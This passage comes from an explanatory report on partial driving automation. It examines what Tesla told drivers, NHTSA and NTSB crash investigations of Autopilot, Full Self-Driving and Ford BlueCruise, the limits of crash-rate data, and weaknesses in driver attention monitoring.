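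In the IIHS survey, about three-quarters of Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users and about half of Autopilot users said their car had never done anything unexpected that required them to intervene. Given that experience, it was reasonable for these drivers to trust the car.

Drivers are more likely to learn about problems that come up often, such as poor steering in curves. In the Dutch test, people who reported a bad experience with lane keeping also tended to report knowing more about the conditions in which it works (a correlation of 0.60). However, their knowledge appears to be self-assessed, and people who know more may also be more likely to recognize a failure.

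### What Tesla has told the public

In its July 2026 letter, part of an investigation into crashes in reduced visibility, NHTSA lists 15 public statements about Full Self-Driving. Eleven come from Tesla and four from its chief executive, Elon Musk. The agency asks the same four questions about each one:

- Does it match what Tesla designed the system to do?
- Does it match what the system has done in testing or on the road?
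- Does it imply more capability or automation than the system has?
- Has Tesla revised or clarified it, or does it plan to?

Several of the statements concern roads and weather. Tesla wrote on X that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", in reply to a video of someone using it in poor visibility. Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its problems with fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another post, Tesla said the system isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions.

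These posts don't distinguish where the software runs from where it performs well. Full Self-Driving may keep going in a whiteout, and Tesla allows it on almost any road. But the posts don't address whether the car would detect a stopped vehicle there, which a driver needs to know.

Other statements on the list concern drivers' attention. When a user asked about texting while using the system, Musk answered yes, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". This answer is close to the looser standard of calibration but contradicts Tesla's manuals, which require attention at all times. Musk also shared a video in which a driver makes and drinks an espresso, leans back out of reach of the wheel and talks about taking a nap.

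In one post, Tesla notes that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years, while its fleet covers that distance every 3.5 minutes, and concludes that the system can react safely to any situation, however rare. The first part is a good argument, because a company that collects data from millions of cars can learn about failures that no single owner would ever see. But recording a rare situation doesn't guarantee that the software will handle it the next time, and owners can't use the fleet's data to judge for themselves whether it will.

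Tesla also warns people by including the word "Supervised" in the product's full name and stating in a footnote on its web page that drivers must actively supervise the system and that it does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA notes that the footnote is in smaller print at the bottom of the page, below a headline in which Tesla promises that the car "Drives for You".

NHTSA has raised this conflict with Tesla before. In 2024 it asked the company to "revisit its communications" so that they would match Tesla's instructions to users (Krisher, *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*). In 2025 Tanya Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, emailed Tesla about a feature that the agency feared would encourage drowsy drivers to switch the system on. Topka asked how the company reconciled the feature and its "conflicting public statements" with its manuals.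 A suggestion from the car might well influence a tired driver more than a post on X.

Tesla's answers about the 15 statements do not appear to be public. They were due on August 12, 2026, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight other requests but not for the one about these statements. Tesla may have asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. It did so in an earlier Autopilot investigation, according to Mihalascu's *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential* (2021).

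In the letter, NHTSA asks questions but draws no conclusions, and it gives no evidence about how many owners saw or believed these statements. It asks Tesla how well consumers' expectations match what the system can do in reduced visibility, and requests any research behind the answer. If Tesla has studied this, its findings could be much more informative than the 2021 surveys.

### Does knowing the limits change use?

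Drivers' beliefs about where a system works do not reliably predict where they use it. About two-thirds of the drivers in the Dutch test thought an unmarked city street was suitable for Autosteer, but Stapel and colleagues found that the Dutch drivers they recorded rarely used automation on slower roads. Although the two studies involved different drivers and the software was often unavailable on such streets, the difference suggests that inconvenience may keep people from acting on some of their mistaken beliefs.

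Better information could also increase use. In the Dutch test, 62.5 percent of drivers said they would have trusted and used the system more if it had given them timely information about its capabilities. Harms and colleagues found that drivers who knew they had a particular system generally reported using it. Both findings rely on drivers' own accounts. More use would be an improvement on suitable freeways, where drivers often leave the systems off.

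Training corrects some mistaken beliefs but not others. DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) describe a study by Singer and Jenness (2020), who trained people on a car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Afterward, most knew that the systems do not work in heavy rain or snow, or where lane markings are badly faded. But most also thought the car would probably or definitely avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked hard or if they came up behind a slow motorcycle, although adaptive cruise control can fail in both situations.

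People may remember limits they can see, such as snow on the road, more easily than limits on what the car can recognize. The second kind is more dangerous because the road looks normal. DeGuzman and Donmez add that drivers without training might know even less. The results concern what people believed, so they don't show whether training changed where people used the systems.

Reminders from the car have mixed effects. Mueller and colleagues asked drivers who had received an attention warning while doing something else, such as eating or texting, whether it had changed how often they did such things:

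| Effect of the warnings, according to drivers | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these things less often | 7% | 36% | 34% |
| Do these things more often | 10% | 19% | 10% |

Most drivers reported no change. The researchers suggest that some may have learned how long they could do something else before the warnings escalated. If so, those drivers learned the limits of the monitoring rather than those of the automation.

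There is some evidence that doubt makes drivers watch more closely. Stapel and colleagues cite an experiment by Louw and Merat (2017) in which drivers who were unsure how much the automation was doing looked around much as they did when driving manually. A display that accurately showed how confident the software was might have a similar effect, but many current cars don't even show when they can no longer detect the lane.

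Knowing the limits can also matter after a driver has seen the danger. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which drivers saw a hazard ahead but did not intervene because they wrongly expected the system to handle it. In one of these studies, by Victor and others (2018), the drivers had their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel, so a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have caught the problem.

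## What do crash records show about use outside the design conditions?

Much of the public evidence on crashes with partial automation comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It began in August 2021 as a preliminary evaluation (PE21-020), became an engineering analysis (EA22-002) in June 2022 and closed in April 2024. The agency found crashes on roads and in weather that Tesla's manual warns about, but also many others on freeways, where Tesla intends drivers to use the system.

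### Sixteen crashes on the right kind of road

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened the case after eleven crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. According to its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2021), most of the crashes happened after dark, and the scenes had markers such as flares, cones and emergency lights. All the Teslas had Autopilot or adaptive cruise control on as they approached.

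By June 2022, investigators had dropped one crash from the group and added six, some involving road-maintenance trucks, for a total of sixteen. All of them happened on controlled-access highways, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), so restricting Autopilot to the roads its manual recommends would not have prevented any of them.

In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. Collision warnings activated in most of the crashes, and emergency braking activated in about half.

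NHTSA had detailed data from eleven of the cars. None of these drivers took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, though all had their hands on the wheel. Nine received either no alert about their attention or none until the last minute before the crash. They were passing the car's attention check but did not react to a lit-up emergency scene.

These crashes are a poor guide to where Autopilot crashes in general, because NHTSA selected them for what the car hit.

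### What was in the quarter?

Investigators also examined a wider set of 191 crashes involving Autopilot or related Tesla features. They excluded 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or because there was too little information to judge.

In about half of the remaining 106 crashes, NHTSA found that the primary factor was the driver failing to intervene or intervening ineffectively. In about a quarter (roughly 26), the primary factor appeared to be use of the system where, according to Tesla's manual, it may have limitations or conditions may interfere with it. The agency's examples are roads other than limited-access highways, and rain, snow or ice that reduces grip or visibility.

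That quarter is the closest public figure to a count of crashes outside the design conditions, but it is very rough. NHTSA did not publish how many of the crashes were outside those conditions because of the road and how many because of the weather. A driver on a rainy freeway is therefore grouped with a driver on a dry arterial, even though they made different mistakes.

Tesla's warnings are also broad. The 2016 manual described adaptive cruise control as primarily for "dry, straight roads", according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). A strict reading would put a lot of ordinary commuting outside the recommended conditions.

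However, the quarter may leave out some off-highway crashes, because NHTSA seems to have given each crash a single primary factor. If a driver on an arterial failed to react to a crossing truck, the agency could have counted the crash under unresponsive drivers instead.

The 106 crashes are not a random sample. The agency chose the 191 crashes they came from because those had enough data for a detailed review and looked typical of broader patterns. With a different selection, the share involving use outside the design conditions might have been a fifth or a third.

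### The 956 crashes in the final review

By the time it closed the case, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them mainly by what happened in the crash:

| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip and control on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
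| Driver unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 | 0 |
| Crash involved Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The agency drew its conclusions from the first three categories, 467 crashes in all.

In the frontal crashes, the hazard was usually in plain view. For 109 of them, investigators could determine how long it would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes and at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. A car at 72 mph travels about 161 m in 5 seconds. At the braking rates used earlier to calculate stopping distances, an attentive driver could stop within that distance even on a wet road.

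In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with usable data, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

The 111 steering crashes have more to do with drivers' confusion about what the car was doing than with where they used Autosteer. When a driver pulled on the wheel, Autosteer canceled but adaptive cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 crashes NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened within 5 seconds of the cancellation.

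The 145 crashes on slippery roads are the clearest evidence of use outside the recommended conditions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case, describes these drivers as using Autopilot in conditions "outside of Tesla's recommendations". The cars typically left the lane almost as soon as they lost grip, and often hit a barrier. None of these crashes was fatal, and the 53 that investigators examined in detail caused three injuries.

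These crashes confirm that some drivers leave Autopilot on when the road is slippery enough to matter.

Slippery-road crashes made up 21 percent of crashes in the three main categories up to August 2022 and 43 percent in the following year. Drivers may have started using Autopilot more in bad weather, but NHTSA's sources also changed. It relied on detailed assessments of video and vehicle data for the earlier crashes, and mainly on Tesla's own descriptions for the later ones, with video and logs for some. The mix of crashes in the records therefore depends partly on how NHTSA gathered them.

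### Where road type went missing

None of NHTSA's 2024 categories is based on road type, so an off-highway crash could be in any of them. NHTSA titled its table of hazard times as a comparison with roadway, but the published version has no roadway column.

Some crashes outside the design conditions were certainly in the frontal group. In July 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway with cross traffic. That March, another Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA does not say what kind of road this was, but school buses don't normally let children off on freeways. In both cases, the agency concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the danger in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

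The agency's three main categories also exclude the 75 crashes with Full Self-Driving Beta, the predecessor of Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Beta could drive on city streets, so its crashes probably happened off the highway more often than the others did.

NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The agency counts both inattention and using Autopilot in unsuitable places as misuse, and does not separate the two. It mainly criticized Autopilot for doing much of the driving but too little to keep drivers engaged. Tesla had already recalled the system over its controls in December 2023.

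### Two crossing trucks and a freeway barrier

Investigations by the NTSB are better for seeing how road type matters, because each one describes the road in detail.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck turning left across US-27A near Williston, Florida. The car was going 74 mph, and its driver died. The road had four lanes and a median but was not a limited-access road. Autopilot was not designed to detect crossing traffic, and the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The car's driver did not brake either, although the NTSB found that both drivers could see far enough to prevent the crash. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

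The manual limited Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads", which a driver might have read as permission to use it on US-27A. Tesla's software classified US-27A as a "preferred" road, even though trucks cross it, and allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot on a two-lane road classified as "non-preferred", where the software still allowed the car to go 5 mph over the speed limit.

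In a very similar crash in March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 on Autopilot traveling at 69 mph hit a truck that was crossing US 441 from a private driveway at about 11 mph. The Tesla driver died without braking or steering away, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The five-mile stretch of highway where they collided has about 34 intersections and private driveways, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020).

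The March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, happened on US-101, a freeway. Autopilot steered a Model X into the paved area between the main lanes and an exit, where it hit a barrier at about 71 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to the system's limitations and to a driver who was probably distracted by a phone game. A fourth Autopilot crash that NTSB investigated, in Culver City, California, is one of NHTSA's sixteen crashes, so it also happened on a controlled-access highway.

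Two of the four crashes were on roads with cross traffic and two were on freeways. NTSB chooses which crashes to investigate, so this even split doesn't show how often crashes happen on each type of road. In Florida, the system encountered a hazard it was never designed to handle, while in Mountain View it failed at steering on the kind of road it was made for. In all four crashes, the driver was not supervising properly, and in both Florida crashes NTSB also faulted the truck driver for failing to yield.

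NTSB has urged manufacturers to restrict where these systems run, but Tesla does not accept that the Florida drivers were outside a design limit. In a letter to NHTSA, NTSB (2021) reported Tesla's position that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". On that view, even a bad choice of road cannot take the system outside its domain. This is hard to reconcile with a manual that tells drivers which roads the system is intended for.

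### How many miles lie behind the crashes?

Even a perfect count of off-highway crashes would not show whether Autopilot was riskier there. For that, we also need to know how many miles people drove with it on each kind of road:

off-highway crash rate ÷ highway crash rate = (off-highway crashes ÷ highway crashes) ÷ (automated off-highway miles ÷ automated highway miles)

As an illustration, suppose that NHTSA's quarter consisted entirely of off-highway crashes and that all the others were on highways. If 10 percent of automated miles were off the highway, then

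(25 ÷ 75) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) = 3.0

and the crash rate off the highway would be three times the highway rate. With 27 percent of automated miles off the highway, the share in the earlier example based on Volvo S90 drivers, the result is quite different:

(25 ÷ 75) ÷ (27 ÷ 73) = 0.9

The off-highway rate would then be slightly lower than the highway rate. Both mileage shares are plausible, so these crashes alone don't show which rate is higher.

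The crash share is uncertain too, because NHTSA's quarter mixes road type with weather and may miss crashes that the agency blamed mainly on the driver. The table shows the ratio of the off-highway rate to the highway rate under different assumptions:

| Assumed share of crashes off the highway | If 10% of automated miles are off the highway | If 27% are |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
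| 40% | 6.0 | 1.8 |

The records are therefore compatible with anything from half the highway rate to six times as much.

At least 145 of the 467 crashes in NHTSA's main categories, or 31 percent, happened on slippery roads. These roads probably made up a smaller share of automated miles than that, so the crash rate was probably higher on them. If they made up 10 percent of miles, the rate was at least four times the rate elsewhere. This assumes that the 467 crashes are reasonably representative.

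A higher crash rate outside the design conditions would not show that automation was to blame, because people also crash more on slippery roads and roads with intersections when they drive manually. To isolate the automation's effect, researchers would need crash rates for manual driving in the same places and conditions, preferably in the same cars.

Crash rates also combine the system's performance with the driver's. If drivers watch more closely on arterials, Autopilot could make many more errors there without crashing more often. A low crash rate would then be better evidence of close supervision than of the system's suitability for the road.

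### What carmakers have to report

NHTSA collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021. The current version took effect in June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a carmaker must report a crash that happened within 30 seconds of a Level 2 system being on if someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The agency expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year.

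The public files include the type of road, so anyone can count reported crashes on highways and elsewhere. But carmakers do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them, so no one can calculate crash rates by road type from these files alone.

In 2017, after the Williston crash, NTSB asked NHTSA to require mileage reports. IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location in a letter to NHTSA. That request came out of research on driverless cars, and "location" might mean a city, in which case the data would not separate arterials from freeways.

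NHTSA decided against adding mileage to its crash-reporting order. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as designed to give early warning of possible defects, not to compare technologies. Collecting mileage would add to companies' burden, and the agency can still request it during an investigation. This is a reasonable way to look for defects in one company's cars, but it leaves outside researchers unable to calculate crash rates.

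The report form has a field for whether the car was within its operational design domain. Complete data from this field would do much to show how often people crash outside the design conditions. However, carmakers can ask NHTSA to keep the entry confidential, along with the software version and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be secret. It is also unclear what a company would enter if, like Tesla, it thinks the concept of an operational design domain doesn't apply to Level 2.

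### Crashes that nobody reports

A carmaker has to report only the crashes it learns about. Ford's telematics system, which sends data from its cars to the company, does not transmit direct signs of a crash such as airbag deployment, according to NTSB. Consumer Reports notes that Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

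Tesla receives far more data automatically, but it also misses crashes. Its cars can send a crash report only if they have a cellular signal and the antenna still works. Tesla largely gets data on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. According to NHTSA, only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telematics had missed.

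These differences make it unfair to rank companies by their number of reports. A company that detects most of its crashes can look worse than one that waits for customers to call. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA considered how long each hazard was visible and whether the driver could have avoided it. It says it did not rely on a simple comparison of crash counts.

The gaps may also distort how crashes appear to be distributed across road types. Slow collisions on city streets are less likely to set off an airbag than fast ones on freeways, and crashes on remote rural roads are more likely to be out of cellular range. Both would make non-freeway crashes underrepresented in the records. Nobody has published an estimate of this effect.

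### Tesla's case for its safety record

Tesla has mileage data for its systems and argues that they make driving safer. According to EVMagz, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one per 702,000 miles for US driving in general. For Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Electrek reports that Tesla claims one major collision per 5.3 million miles, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver.

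Tesla acknowledges that it counts crashes differently from the government, and that some of the assumptions it uses to adjust for this could raise or lower the US average. The company maintains that the improvement is still large.

Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the fine print undermines Tesla's headline claims. One problem is that the US average represents cars more than 12 years old, while Teslas are newer and have more safety equipment. The Autopilot comparison is also weak because it compares miles driven largely on highways with miles driven on every kind of road.

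Differences in how crashes are counted could be just as important. NHTSA notes that Tesla typically expresses its crash rates as miles per deployment of an airbag or similar device. Only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment, so if the national figure included every police-reported crash, Tesla's cars could appear five or six times safer even if they crashed as often as other cars.

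Tesla has also published a much better comparison, between its own cars with Full Self-Driving on and its own cars driven by hand with active safety features. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety evidence, reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile with the system on, depending on the class of road. EVwire gives the North American results for 2025 by type of road. The last column below shows how much more dangerous the manual miles would have to be, for reasons unrelated to the system, to produce the whole difference:

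| Type of road | Reduction in major collisions | Extra risk of manual miles needed to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Highways | 44.7% | 1.8 times |
| Arterials | 68.8% | 3.2 times |
| Urban roads | 49.6% | 2.0 times |
| Local streets | 40.3% | 1.7 times |

Some of the difference probably comes from when the system is used and who uses it. Drivers tend to take over when driving gets harder, and people who pay for Full Self-Driving may differ from those who don't. These causes could easily account for a factor of 1.7, but a factor of 3.2 is harder to explain this way. If the arterial figure holds up, supervised use of the system on those roads was safer than driving by hand.

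That would count in Tesla's favor, but it concerns a system that Tesla allows on arterials. Tesla has published no comparable breakdown by road type for Autopilot.

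## What happens when a system fails on a road where its use is allowed?

A system may be unable to handle everything that happens on a road where its use is allowed. All sixteen emergency-scene crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot case happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla recommends for Autopilot. Federal investigators have since examined two more groups of crashes on permitted roads. In one, Teslas using Full Self-Driving crashed in glare, fog and dust, and in the other, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stopped cars on interstates at night.

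### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024, after four reported crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with Full Self-Driving on. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the causes included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the cars hit and killed a pedestrian.

The agency first described the alleged problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. It later narrowed this to Tesla's degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla developed that system in 2021, when it began to drop radar, and the warning is very important in a car that has only cameras.

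On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The Autopilot case went through the same stage before Tesla's recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice that closed the first stage, counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

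NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The wording is unclear about whether these crashes are among the nine. A second NHTSA notice with the same title opened the engineering analysis. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and lists six more recent crashes for review.

The nine known crashes should be compared with the miles driven in glare, fog or dust, but the number of those miles isn't public. Customers had driven more than 8 billion miles with the system by February 2026, or roughly 900 million for each known crash. If 1 percent of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, there was one known crash per 9 million such miles. If the share was 0.1 percent, there was one per 900,000.

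NHTSA believes the count may also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

### How a warning can come too late

In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA breaks the warning process into steps and asks how long each one takes. First, the fog or glare comes into view. The software then has to recognize it, decide whether to keep driving or hand over control, and alert the driver. In simplified form:

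time to respond = time from loss of visibility to impact − time to recognize the problem − time to issue the alert

Suppose a car enters a dust cloud 6 seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle. If the software takes 4 seconds to recognize the dust and another half second to issue the alert, the driver has 1.5 seconds left. The stopping distances given earlier assumed a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, so the car would hit the vehicle just as the driver began to brake. These numbers are invented to illustrate how an accurate alert can come too late to be useful.

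Whether the system recognizes a degraded view depends partly on how readily the software is set to warn. NHTSA asks about the training data and cutoff points for two versions, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The questions imply that Tesla trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to tell a degraded view from a clear one. A low cutoff would produce early warnings but many false alarms, and raising it would reduce the false alarms but cause the software to miss more real problems.

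False alarms annoy drivers, who may learn to ignore them. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether these changes made the software miss more cases of poor visibility.

Drivers who expect a warning may also take its absence as reassurance. Suppose that in light fog a driver thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the cameras' view is too poor. If *d* is the share of such cases in which the system issues an alert, and there are no false alarms, then

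chance that the view is too poor, given no alert = (1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d*)

A driver who believes the system catches 90 percent of cases will conclude from the lack of an alert that the chance has fallen to 9 percent. If the system catches only 30 percent, the chance is still 41 percent. The driver reasons correctly from a wrong belief about the alerts.

### Tesla's changes to the system

In 2024 Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognize when they needed to intervene.

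A milder alert might make sense if the old one often gave false alarms. But a silent alert reaches only a driver who is looking at the display, and in fog a careful driver is probably looking at the road. Ford accounts for this in BlueCruise's distraction alerts, the first of which is silent if the driver is already looking at the instrument panel but includes a chime if the driver is looking anywhere else off the road.

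The change in color and sound probably doesn't explain most of the nine crashes. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before the change. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the main problem was a missing or late alert, which a chime would not have fixed.

Tesla also began developing an update to the detection itself on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which could mean anything from a slightly earlier alert to no crash at all. The analysis also implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

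NHTSA's concerns cover the system before and after the update. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described another improvement, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If that is right, it could solve one of the three main problems, but it seems less likely to solve the other two, fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon-counting would have improved detection.

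### Where the case stands

The July letter contains 24 requests. Besides the questions about detection and alerts, NHTSA asks where drivers may place their hands while using Full Self-Driving, what other activities Tesla considers acceptable, and how both affect a driver's ability to take over in poor visibility. It also asks what kinds of misuse Tesla considered when developing the system. If Tesla doesn't plan a recall for changes related to the alleged defect, it has to explain why.

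In one request, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, separated into Full Self-Driving, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving. This would help, but NHTSA did not ask for a breakdown by weather or type of road, so even a complete answer would not provide a crash rate for driving in fog.

NHTSA extended the August deadline to September 23 for eight of its requests to Tesla, including those about the details of each crash, the photon-counting update, the driver alerts and false braking. The request about the yellow alert kept its original deadline. Tesla could face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day if it fails to respond fully.

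As of early December 2026, no reply from Tesla appears to be public, and there is no sign that NHTSA has closed the case or that Tesla has announced a recall over it.

### Two stopped-car crashes on interstates

The BlueCruise crashes are much better documented. NTSB published its report on them in March 2026. Both involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode and happened in clear, dry weather inside one of Ford's Blue Zones.

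| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | February 24, 2024, 9:48 p.m. | March 3, 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Road | Interstate 10 | Interstate 95, in a work zone |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| Light | Dark, with street lighting | Dark, with little direct lighting at the site |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda stopped in the center lane | A Hyundai stopped behind a Toyota in the left lane |
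| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio, the road was straight and the Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet. At that speed, the Ford's driver had nearly 12 seconds to see it and about three times the distance needed to stop. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard, which may be why the car was there, though NTSB couldn't establish the reason.

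The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's center screen to a charging station. Afterward, he told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

In Philadelphia, the Toyota had broken down, and the Hyundai's driver had stopped behind it to help. The Hyundai's driver was getting out and the Toyota's driver was standing beside the car when the Ford hit it, killing both men.

The Ford's 23-year-old driver had been drinking. A hospital test of her blood serum about three and a half hours after the crash showed 0.126 g/dL of alcohol. A separate blood sample, taken at an unrecorded time, showed 0.078 g/dL and traces of cannabis. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08 g/dL.

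She was also going 27 mph over the limit. Ford's speed assistance, if a driver turns it on, can hold the car to the posted limit plus a margin of up to 20 mph. The car's map still listed the usual limit of 55 mph. With the largest margin, the assistance could have allowed 75 mph if it used the map, or 65 mph if the camera had read a work-zone sign. Investigators couldn't tell whether the assistance was on, because the car doesn't record that.

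### Why neither car braked

Both cars were going faster than 65 mph, so their adaptive cruise control would not have slowed for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. The other system that could have braked, automatic emergency braking, was on in both cars but never activated.

The Philadelphia car recorded what its software detected. Two seconds before impact, the combined camera and radar data showed only a moving vehicle well to the right, probably a Toyota Corolla in the next lane. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the software registered no vehicle. But a still image from the car's camera, taken one second before impact, shows the stopped Hyundai about 100 feet ahead.

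The software registered the Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. Emergency braking requires a 5. Even full braking at that point would have cut the speed only from about 72 to 61 mph, assuming the brakes could slow the car at 1 g immediately. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded the same data saved nothing, possibly because it lost power in the crash. As a result, no one can say whether that car's sensors detected the Honda.

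NTSB found that the Fords' collision warning and emergency braking likely could not handle approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark, though FMVSS 127 covers this situation. So the cars don't seem to have malfunctioned, and another Mach-E of that year might well have done the same on the same road.

Other drivers had just avoided the stopped cars. In San Antonio, the driver of a Chevrolet changed lanes quickly and got past the Honda. In Philadelphia, another driver swerved around the Hyundai but lost control and hit the barriers, so the hazard was evidently hard to avoid even for someone driving by hand. NTSB still concluded that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to see the stopped cars and begin to avoid them.

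### How the drivers passed the attention check

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds, the system gives an alert. If the driver doesn't look back, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

The timer's weakness is that a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the 5 seconds. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat indefinitely without an alert. That driver would be looking away 96 percent of the time, and at 75 mph the car would cover more than 500 feet between glances.

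The San Antonio driver came close to that percentage with shorter glances. In the last 5 seconds, he looked at the center screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. His three glances at the road added up to at most 0.4 seconds, or 8 percent of the time. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that he was definitely paying attention to the road.

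The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness in the monitoring system, which could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held in the same line of sight. The system recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road for all of the last 5 seconds before the crash. An image taken 2 seconds before the crash shows her facing forward with her left hand around a dark object near the top of the steering wheel, and NTSB thinks she was probably using a phone. She could have used a phone in that position without setting off an alert.

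The system also wasn't designed to detect drowsiness or impairment. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from unevenness in the driver's steering, but it can't work while BlueCruise is steering, when a drowsy driver has the least to do.

The Philadelphia driver got an alert 26 seconds before impact, and the data show that her eyes were back on the road 3 seconds later. The San Antonio driver got alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, but within 3 seconds of the last one he was again looking mostly at the screen. A system that tracked his glances over a longer period might have detected that he kept looking back at the screen.

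### Was overreliance the cause?

The NTSB attributes both crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond, which it traces partly to overreliance on BlueCruise. It also lists the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing cause in San Antonio. The contributing causes it lists in Philadelphia include the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed controls properly with the automation.

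People also look at navigation screens and drive drunk without any automation, so it is unclear how much BlueCruise contributed. The evidence that it did is stronger in San Antonio. A driver steering by hand at 75 mph has to keep checking the lane, which makes it hard to look away for more than 90 percent of a 5-second period. BlueCruise made this easy for the San Antonio driver because it kept the car in its lane whether or not he looked at the road.

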